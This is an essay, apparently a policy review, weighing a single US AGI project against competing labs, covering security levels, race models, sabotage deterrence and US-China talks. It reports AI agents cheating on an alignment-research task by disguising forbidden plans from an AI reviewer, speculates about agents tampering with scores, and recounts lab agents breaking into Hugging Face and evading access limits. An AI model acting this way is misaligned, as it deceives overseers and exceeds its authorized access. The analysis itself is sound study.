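Soon after Aschenbrenner published his case for imminent AGI, Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard that runs to May 21, 2026, most of the technology and infrastructure predictions it examined had come true, gained support or remained on track, but most of what Aschenbrenner wanted from governments had not happened. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. Export controls, which he had hoped would protect the American lead, had become looser.

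The U.S. government has become more involved, as he expected. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, and by October the president had set up a Super Intelligence Force. But neither step created the merged project he described. His prediction runs to 2028, so it has not failed. Private investors have meanwhile supplied money on the scale he expected from Congress, which weakens one of his reasons for thinking Congress would have to take part.

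### Automated alignment research in 2026

A paper from August 2026 provides some direct evidence about the technical half of the plan. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that did alignment research largely on their own. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Their task was to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in other models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken beliefs).

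Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each attempt. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's behavior or using the test data. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

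(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

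The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct contest, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150.

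Another experiment resembles Aschenbrenner's plan more closely, because a weaker model worked on a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a behavioral audit, against 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet had been optimizing for that audit, and the early version had already had some alignment-relevant training. The two models were also very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability.

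These results support the view that AI can speed up alignment research before superintelligence arrives, but they are much weaker evidence that it can align a superintelligence. The agents succeeded on failures that people had already identified and knew how to measure, whereas superalignment concerns work that people cannot judge. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that worried Aschenbrenner most. They also warn that some failures may appear only after days of work by an AI agent. Researchers could not test fixes for those in 30 minutes, so alignment might fall behind capabilities.

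Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the 39 resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the detected attempts became a reported result. However, the reviewer was itself Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared blind spots with the agents it checked, and the true rate could be higher. These agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable agent that did try might tamper with the scoring or report only its favorable runs, and people would then rely on its results to decide whether its successor was safe.

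## The case that one secured project would be safer than competing laboratories

Aschenbrenner wanted one project because he thought it could protect the American lead and use part of that lead to work on alignment. People who reject his timetable can still make three separate arguments that one project would be safer than several competing laboratories, based on domestic competition, security and the power to pause.

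Competing laboratories have reasons to hurry. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers and researchers to a company that doesn't. If the leading American laboratories belonged to one project, no domestic rival could overtake it while it tested a model.

Separate laboratories also give spies several targets, and a spy needs to breach only one to steal a frontier model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and closer help from the intelligence agencies.

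Proponents argue that a laboratory that pauses on its own may lose its lead to a less careful company, while the director of a single project could order a pause that applied to every leading American developer at once.

Each of these arguments could be right while the others are wrong. For example, the government could protect several laboratories without merging them, and a director with the power to pause might never use it.

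### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of laboratory security use a scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, ranging from cracked passwords and bribed employees to armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They then defined a security level (SL) for each class:

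- SL1 protects against amateurs.
- SL2 protects against professional hackers who take easy opportunities and put only moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3 protects against cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders.
- SL4 protects against most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies.
- SL5 protects against those agencies' top-priority operations.

The same agency could be the attacker at SL4 and SL5, depending on how badly it wants the weights, so a laboratory might need SL5 just because its models had become more valuable. The upper levels are also less certain. The experts agreed fairly well about what criminals could do but much less about states, and RAND warned that most advanced state operations never become public.

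Laboratories do not publish their security levels. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, while a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years. Specialists were still working out what SL5 would involve in 2026, when the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was published. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a national effort to reach that level. It would be surprising if any laboratory had already reached it.

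Thiergart argues that laboratories can reach SL4 by themselves but that SL5 will require industry and government to work together. This supports government help, though not necessarily a merger. A government project without customers would have one clear advantage, because it could disconnect its machines from outside networks entirely. RAND's researchers assumed that companies must keep their models online for customers, which limits how far they can isolate those models. Thiergart considers it an open question whether a model could serve users at all under SL5.

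A merger would do less to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training more efficient. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can pass on some of these in a brief conversation. Weights sit in a few data centers, but insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, so RAND considers them far harder to contain. Merging the laboratories might make the problem worse, because a single spy inside the project could learn what all of them had discovered.

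### The Gladstone investigation

In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, make a detailed case for better protection. They describe a 12-month investigation in which they interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers and executives, former intelligence officers, constitutional lawyers and data center builders. In November 2024 they also toured a working AI data center with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it.

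The operators concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. Cheap additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack. Sabotage can also make theft easier, because a project that loses its secure data center may have to move its work to a less secure one. RAND's levels cover only theft, so even a laboratory at SL5 might still be vulnerable to sabotage.

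A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two security flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model weights. He said managers knew about the flaws but left them unfixed for months. He did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed them.

Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Outsiders cannot check this, because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the published version is heavily redacted. They also advise readers to assume that China has shared the stolen secrets with its leading AI companies, though they acknowledge having no specific information about which ones. Their more modest conclusion, that the laboratories could not keep out a determined state, fits Thiergart's estimate and is easier to accept.

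An expert who works with the laboratories told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a massive investment. On that estimate, a laboratory that began in April 2025, when they finished their report, would have reached SL4 between October 2026 and April 2027 at the earliest. SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new data centers. A government that merged the laboratories during a crisis would therefore inherit their existing weaknesses and might need years to correct them.

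Harris and Harris also asked 12 current and former laboratory researchers to estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Their estimates typically ranged from 10% to 80%, and researchers with a financial stake in a laboratory gave similar answers to those without one. The sample is small and the range is too wide to be much use as a forecast, but the answers show that some of the people closest to the work thought the danger was substantial.

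Harris and Harris treat control and security as one problem. An enemy with access to the training data might plant a hidden backdoor, leaving the United States with a weapon that someone else could command. Under their proposal, leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would have to approve any training run likely to produce a dangerous system. A full-time official for AI control would report directly to the project's leadership, and the project would be able to halt if it found a serious breach or evidence that people could not control the next system.

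Harris and Harris do not want the government to run the work itself. Most of the energy, defense and national security specialists they consulted doubted that it could manage such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris think the Department of Energy would probably be the best department to oversee it. Officials would supervise at a high level and monitor security, control and the chain of command, while the private laboratories supplied the technical expertise. Many of their recommendations, such as sharing intelligence about threats with laboratories and having the National Security Agency help with their defenses, would not require a merger. Their findings therefore support protecting the laboratories more than combining them.

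### Private laboratories in 2026

Events in 2026 gave advocates of a single pause rule better evidence. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for one project predicts that a company will make its willingness to pause depend on how close its rivals are, even after promising to pause on its own.

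In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The attack ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until July 20.

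A leading laboratory had failed to contain its agents and had taken a week to notice. A government facility cut off from the internet might have prevented the attack. But a merged project would use similar models and many of the same engineers, so it could make similar mistakes. The public learned about this attack because the victim, an independent company, reported it and outside evaluators then published their own findings, whereas an attack by a secret project's agents might have no victim free to report it.

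The laboratories did stop some of their work voluntarily. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on internet access. It also shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

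Companies will sometimes stop even while rivals continue. But OpenAI paused only after its agents had already caused trouble, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A common rule could require a pause before an accident and let someone else decide when it ended. The director of a government project might not be stricter than a chief executive, however, since the director would also be under pressure to produce results.

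Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that a government project might have been better. But building AGI inside the government from the start would have been quite different from merging large companies that already have investors and customers.

### Forethought's doubts about centralization

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the single-project argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they updated in March 2025. They call it a rough research note and think nobody should be very confident that centralization would be good. They tentatively judge that it would be bad on balance.

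They agree that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but think the reduction might be small. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow down separate companies. Competition can also improve safety. Companies have reason to look for flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. But while customers can see that a chatbot gives bad answers, they probably can't tell whether it would deceive its developers.

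A merger could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all Western computing power might increase the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories, and bureaucracy or a loss of innovation might slow the American project. Hadshar and Davidson also point out that a project founded to beat China might be politically difficult to stop, even with a large lead. This weakens the argument about pausing, since the director of a merged project would have the power to stop but would find it harder to justify doing so.

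Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from but also a more attractive target, which thieves might attack earlier and more seriously. Having fewer projects means fewer separate security systems to attack, but weak points also increase with the number of employees and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than several smaller ones combined. Forethought therefore thinks a merger would be more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has great skill and would have an even stronger motive.

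Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several projects, although they acknowledge they are not security experts. Protecting several may be harder in practice than they suggest. If SL5 requires new buildings and specially made components, the government could probably equip one project sooner than five.

Hadshar and Davidson are mainly concerned about power, and think a single project would make a coup easier. Without rival projects, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. Competing companies also have a strong incentive to sell good models widely and cheaply, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself, leaving the rest of society with much weaker AI. A single project would probably also work more closely with the president.

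Good design could reduce these problems. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. However, its leaders could abandon such rules once they had enough power, whereas a company cannot simply decide to have no competitors. Strong security would also make the models harder to share, because a project that isolated its best system from outside networks could hardly let thousands of companies use it.

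The conclusion depends heavily on how likely misalignment is to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put the probability below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. It is also lower than most of the answers Harris and Harris received, although the questions were not identical. If a single project reduced the risk by a fifth, it would lower a 50% risk by ten percentage points but a 5% risk by only one. Someone who started with the higher estimate might therefore accept a lot of concentrated power in return for the added safety. Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce the risk significantly, mainly because it expects China to speed up.

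### More projects, more chances to fail

Readers of the Forethought analysis have objected that more projects mean more chances for someone to build a misaligned system. If three laboratories each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14% (1 − 0.95³). A single project could then be more than twice as risky as any one laboratory and still be safer than the three together. The same calculation applies to the theft of model weights, since a thief needs to succeed at only one laboratory.

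This is a good objection if a single failure would be enough to cause a catastrophe, but it is weaker if the laboratories would tend to fail together. They use similar training methods and hire from the same group of researchers, so a flaw that causes one to fail may cause all of them to fail. If they always failed together, the combined risk would stay at 5%, and closing two of the three laboratories would not reduce it. A pooled project might also reach dangerous capabilities sooner than any of the laboratories would alone.

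Having several projects could help with failures that are serious but not catastrophic. A laboratory can learn from a rival's accident before training a similar system, and independent researchers may notice problems that the developer missed. These benefits require the laboratories to disclose what went wrong and give one another time to respond, which companies in a close race may be reluctant to do.

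### The case for regulated private projects

Adam Thierer argues more broadly against government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote it in June, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies and journalists reported that senior officials were discussing whether the government should take shares in them. Thierer rejects both outright ownership and softer arrangements such as equity stakes. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, but if the government owned AI companies, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He thinks broad taxes or generally applicable regulation could address concerns about AI with less harm to innovation and freedom.

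The argument for competition applies to alignment research as well as commercial products. While superalignment remains unsolved, it would be risky to let one director choose a method for everyone. But companies develop what customers will pay for, and Harris and Harris argue that they have little commercial reason to fund control techniques for superintelligence, because the techniques they use now mostly protect their brands. The government could pay for that research without owning the laboratories, which is compatible with Thierer's preference for competition.

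Hadshar and Davidson also reject the common claim that centralization is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of laboratories, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. A leading company might still use automated research to get far ahead of everyone else. To prevent that, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit its lead but also put powerful weights in more places where spies could steal them.

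Private laboratories would still need a common way to pause. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that companies might have to get approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. This would prevent companies from undercutting one another without making them merge. The regulator would have to identify dangerous training runs in advance and be willing to refuse a company that had already spent billions of dollars preparing for one. They acknowledge that it is difficult to regulate such a young field well. They also expect that both competing laboratories and a single project would need a competent government to go well, so officials who could not regulate five laboratories well would probably struggle to run one project safely.

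## The case that a national project would intensify the race

Forethought doubts that a merger would make AGI much safer, mainly because it expects China to speed up in response. Other critics base their entire case on China's response, arguing that an American project would lead China to work faster, steal more or attack, and that any of these would use up the time the project was meant to provide for safety work.

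### Why the reasons for racing count against it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) grant the assumptions behind a race, namely that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then ask how a rival that believed the same things would react.

An advantage of this kind would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Even if China couldn't win a war against the United States, it would be fairly safe from attack because it could destroy American cities in return. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. If Chinese leaders expected this from an American project,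 they would have to act before it succeeded. They might attack data centers and chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles and hope the war stayed limited.

China could also try to steal the project's work. Katzke and Futerman argue that this leaves the United States with a dilemma. If Chinese spies can get in, China can keep pace and the project gains little, but if they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack. The tight security that Aschenbrenner wanted would protect the American lead, but by preventing theft it would also remove China's less violent way of avoiding defeat.

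Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might still race without a serious risk of war. China might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but its construction sites, power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Finally, China might think it had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be close and the American project would have no time to spare for safety.

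Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects AI to provide a decisive advantage should also consider loss of control more likely, and more damaging, than someone who doesn't. An AI that could defeat a great power's military could also defeat its own makers. It would probably have to improve very quickly to get that far, since rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. Rapid improvement would leave engineers little time to check whether their control methods still worked. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

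This argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who wants AGI for its economic benefits and expects several countries to have it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But without the prospect of a decisive advantage, an emergency program loses its main justification.

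Their prediction of an attack is more speculative. They cite a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is evidence of how the players reasoned, but Chinese leaders might be much more cautious when a mistake could mean nuclear war.

A war could also start without a deliberate plan to stop the project. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials can count missiles but cannot reliably measure AI capability. Each side could therefore enter a crisis believing it was stronger, or that it had to act before the balance shifted. They mention several reasons why these fears might be exaggerated, including political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But a country that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might still strike first.

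The nuclear comparison may encourage officials to think this way. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She thinks the analogy is useful as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility, but she adds that the harm can arise differently. A nuclear weapon causes harm when someone launches it, whereas an AI company can release a model that other people later use to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. She wants the government to have the space and time to deal with such threats. A race would give it less of both, and winning would not remove the dangers that come from how people use the model.

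### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, reaches a similar conclusion about a Manhattan-style project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper argues that a country making an open bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage it. The rivals might begin by spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and finally bomb data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

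*Superintelligence Strategy* presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way governments could keep the peace. If every country knew that a bid for dominance would fail because rivals would sabotage it, none would have much reason to make one. A large, secure government site built for superintelligence would be an obvious target. The paper instead recommends that the United States compete in AI generally, keep dangerous models and chips away from terrorists, and make the threat of sabotage clear enough that no country miscalculates.

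Barnett and Scher are less confident that such a standoff would last. For it to last, countries would need to be able to see how far their rivals had got and to damage their projects. The huge clusters of chips used for training make both possible today, but this could change if developers found ways to train with less hardware. Laboratories would also need to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage their work. RAND's SL5 security level, which is meant to keep out even the best state hackers, would therefore undermine MAIM if it worked.

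Private laboratories could also be attacked under MAIM. If China thought OpenAI was about to build a decisive weapon, it could attack OpenAI's data centers whether or not the government owned them. A declared national project would, however, change China's view of American intentions. Chinese officials can see a company's new model as a commercial product, but they could hardly see a Pentagon program to win a race to superintelligence that way.

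### MIRI's national project scenario

Barnett and Scher compare a US national project with three other ways events might go. In one, the government continues to regulate companies lightly. In another, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. In the one they favor, governments build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, which they call an "off switch," and eventually use it. They rate the risks as follows:

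| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Lock-in means the world gets stuck with bad values or a bad government, such as a permanent dictatorship. Misuse covers attacks by terrorists and other malicious or careless people.

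Barnett and Scher's ratings are judgments, but they are more favorable to a national project than one might expect from its critics. They rate the risk of losing control as high both for the project and for lightly regulated companies. They also think the project would be much better at preventing misuse, because it would keep powerful models in fewer hands and could apply safeguards centrally. They object that it would add a high risk of war and lock-in while leaving the risk of losing control in the top category. Someone who thought a single project could significantly reduce that risk, as Aschenbrenner does, could accept much of their analysis and still prefer the project.

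They list seven things the project would have to do:

- stay ahead of other countries;
- keep advanced capabilities away from terrorists;
- avoid war;
- overcome any limits in hardware or software;
- avoid building a misaligned system;
- turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage;
- prevent a power grab by its own leaders or other failures of government.

Even if the project had an independent 90% chance of managing each of these, it would have only a 48% chance of managing all seven. The 90% is illustrative, and the real chances would not be independent. For instance, a larger technical lead might make success on some items more likely but also increase the risk of war.

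### How a race reduces safety

The critics often cite *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, set by chance, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so every team can go faster by taking less care. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*.

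A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with no enmity doesn't mind whose safe win it is. If its enmity is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, so it will accept a lot of danger to avoid losing.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *m*, each of *n* teams will choose

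*s* = *m* ÷ (*n* × *e*)

up to a limit of 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. A larger *m* leads to more, because skill then does more to decide the winner and cutting corners does less. With *m* and *e* both set to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

Merging the American laboratories would reduce the number of teams, which makes the race safer in this model, but it could also increase enmity. With two American laboratories and one Chinese one, *m* at 1 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 33%. Merging the two American laboratories would cut that risk to zero if enmity stayed the same, but raise it to 50% if enmity rose to 1. These values are illustrative, but they show that the same merger could lower or raise the risk depending on how China reacts.

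Information can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% once each team knows its own capability. A weak team then knows it must take risks to have a chance, while a strong one can still lose if it is too careful. This complicates the case for transparency. Inspecting each other's projects may help rivals verify an agreement to stop, but without one they may learn only how much safety they need to sacrifice.

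When the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader can work out exactly how careful it can be without losing its lead. With an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level equal to its advantage over the runner-up, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by abandoning safety. This gives a formal basis for Aschenbrenner's belief that a project needs a long lead to be safe.

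In this highly simplified model, teams choose only once, they can't sign a treaty or attack each other, and safety never improves performance. In practice, an AI that ignored its operators would be less useful to a company or an army, so even reckless developers have some reason to work on control. The model also treats the leader's advantage as fixed, but critics of a national project think that trying to increase it may shrink it.

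### When a project buys time and when it loses it

Suppose the leading American laboratory is 6 months ahead of China but needs 8 months of safety work before it can build a superintelligence it can control. If it takes the full 8 months, China will overtake it.

The government then merges the American laboratories. Their pooled chips and researchers increase the lead to 10 months, 2 more than the safety work needs. But China responds by merging its own laboratories, giving them priority for chips and increasing its spying, which cuts the American lead to 5 months. The project is now 3 months short, so it is in a worse position than the laboratory was before the merger.

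The result depends on the size of the response:

| Months lost to the rival's response | Remaining lead | Compared with the 8 months needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 months | 2 months to spare |
| 2 | 8 months | Just enough |
| 4 | 6 months | 2 months short, as before the merger |
| 5 | 5 months | 3 months short |

The merger adds 4 months to the lead, so the lead grows only if China's response removes less than that. The safety work is possible only if the response removes no more than 2 months. If it removed 3, the project would gain a month but still not have enough time for that work.

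The time needed for safety work matters as much as the length of the lead. If the work took only 4 months, the laboratory would have had enough time without merging, and the project would still have enough after China responded. If it took 5½ months, the merger would make an adequate lead inadequate. If it took 2 years, none of these leads would help much. This last case is close to the view of Barnett and Scher, who think a safe approach could require decades of research.

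Timing could also change the answer. China might need a year to reorganize its laboratories, and the project might finish its safety work before then. That would be a reason to start the project late and quietly, though starting late would leave less time to fix the security weaknesses that Harris and Harris found. The example also assumes that the project's leaders use their lead for safety work. If they use it to build a more powerful model instead, a longer lead would not improve safety.

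### Replies to the critics

The public evidence does not show that China is running a crash program to build AGI, and Rendall and colleagues also conclude that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This makes a large Chinese response to a national project more plausible, because a country that is not yet trying its hardest can try much harder. Supporters of a project can argue that China is already racing. If so, it could add little effort in response, and the project would keep most of the 4 months.

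Supporters can also argue that a large lead allows caution, and both the race model and the arithmetic support this. But a large lead also gives China the most reason to attack. A country 3 months behind may hope to catch up, while one 3 years behind may decide that sabotage is its only chance. A project would therefore have to get far enough ahead to slow down and also convince China that it intended to do so. Convincing China would be easier if the United States had promised in advance to share the benefits or to accept limits on how it used the system, and harder if it had announced that it sought military dominance.

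But sabotage might fail. The United States could keep copies of the weights in several places, spread its training over many sites and repair damaged buildings. The operators who toured a data center for Harris and Harris thought it would be cheap to disable, but a project that expected attacks would presumably build better defenses. China would also have to time its attack well, because attacking too early would risk war over a system that might never have worked, and by the time of a later attack the system might already exist.

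An attack could also escalate beyond what China wanted. An American president might treat the bombing of a data center in Texas like the bombing of a military base. Chinese leaders would know this, so they might prefer theft or minor cyberattacks that they could deny. This makes a full-scale war less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest, but persistent theft and small acts of sabotage could still eliminate the project's 5-month lead.

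### Verified limits

Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to agree not to build superintelligence, and each to check that the other is complying. In reply to the many people who expect such an agreement to fail because each country would be tempted to cheat, they argue that neither would want to if it understood the dangers of racing.

In their example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would build it, since a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. But it would hold back if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

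The general version of this situation is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, read in the order that fits their explanation, give each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by holding back if the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does.

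With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. Even inspections that are far from perfect could provide that much confidence. But the threshold depends heavily on how bad racing is. If racing alone were worth 9.5 and a race between both countries were worth 4 to each, a country would need to be 89% confident that the other would hold back. If racing alone were worth more than 10, a country would want to race even if it completely trusted the other to hold back. Aschenbrenner thinks that a careful American project could align superintelligence and use it to protect democracy, so he might well put the value above 10. The disagreement over treaties is therefore partly about how hard alignment is.

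Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance also see military secrets. It works best when the forbidden activity looks different from civilian activity and happens in separate places. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence development would meet these conditions, because it would take enormous data centers that satellites could see. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on chips could provide further evidence.

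This is probably the weakest part of their proposal. Satellites can show a data center but not what its chips are computing. Companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to train their next commercial model, and an AI that automated AI research might start as one of those models. Inspectors would need to examine the training itself, which would again risk exposing secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power.

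Barnett and Scher would go further and restrict frontier AI development worldwide until researchers had good reason to think it safe. They want governments to build the off switch now, even if those governments disagree about when to use it, because one might need it after a terrorist attack or a serious accident. They admit that a halt would be hard to enforce, would delay the benefits of AI and would not be a complete strategy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that countries could come to support a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

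### An international project

Countries could also build AGI together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits of the consortium's work. In the race model, this would reduce the number of teams to one and remove the need to trade safety for speed. The plan would also require countries to trust the consortium with more power than any of them had alone.

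Forethought examined the design of an international AGI project in January 2026. It had earlier suggested Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global communications satellite network, as a model. The United States founded Intelsat with other countries in 1964 and initially held a majority of the votes. An AGI project like this would be easier for the US government to accept than one that gave every country an equal say, and it could use American laboratories.

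A project that the United States controlled might not reassure China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, the US-led satellite consortium, and later set up its own network, Intersputnik. A coalition of democracies, like the one Aschenbrenner wanted, could provoke the same response as a purely American project if China saw it as an alliance against it. China would have little reason to stop its own work without access to the results and some way to block military uses. Granting these would make Congress less likely to support the project, and would bring Chinese staff or inspectors close to technology that the United States has spent years trying to keep from China.

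### What the US-China dialogue has produced

In the autumn of 2026, the two governments tried something much more modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round of AI talks in September, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the technology Super Intelligence and Beijing called it AI.

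The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But the governments would first have to find out about the accident. The channel would have been little use in the week before OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably taken part in the Hugging Face attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two countries would then have to agree on when to alert each other.

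On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in overseas data centers. China objected, but Xi and Trump still met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

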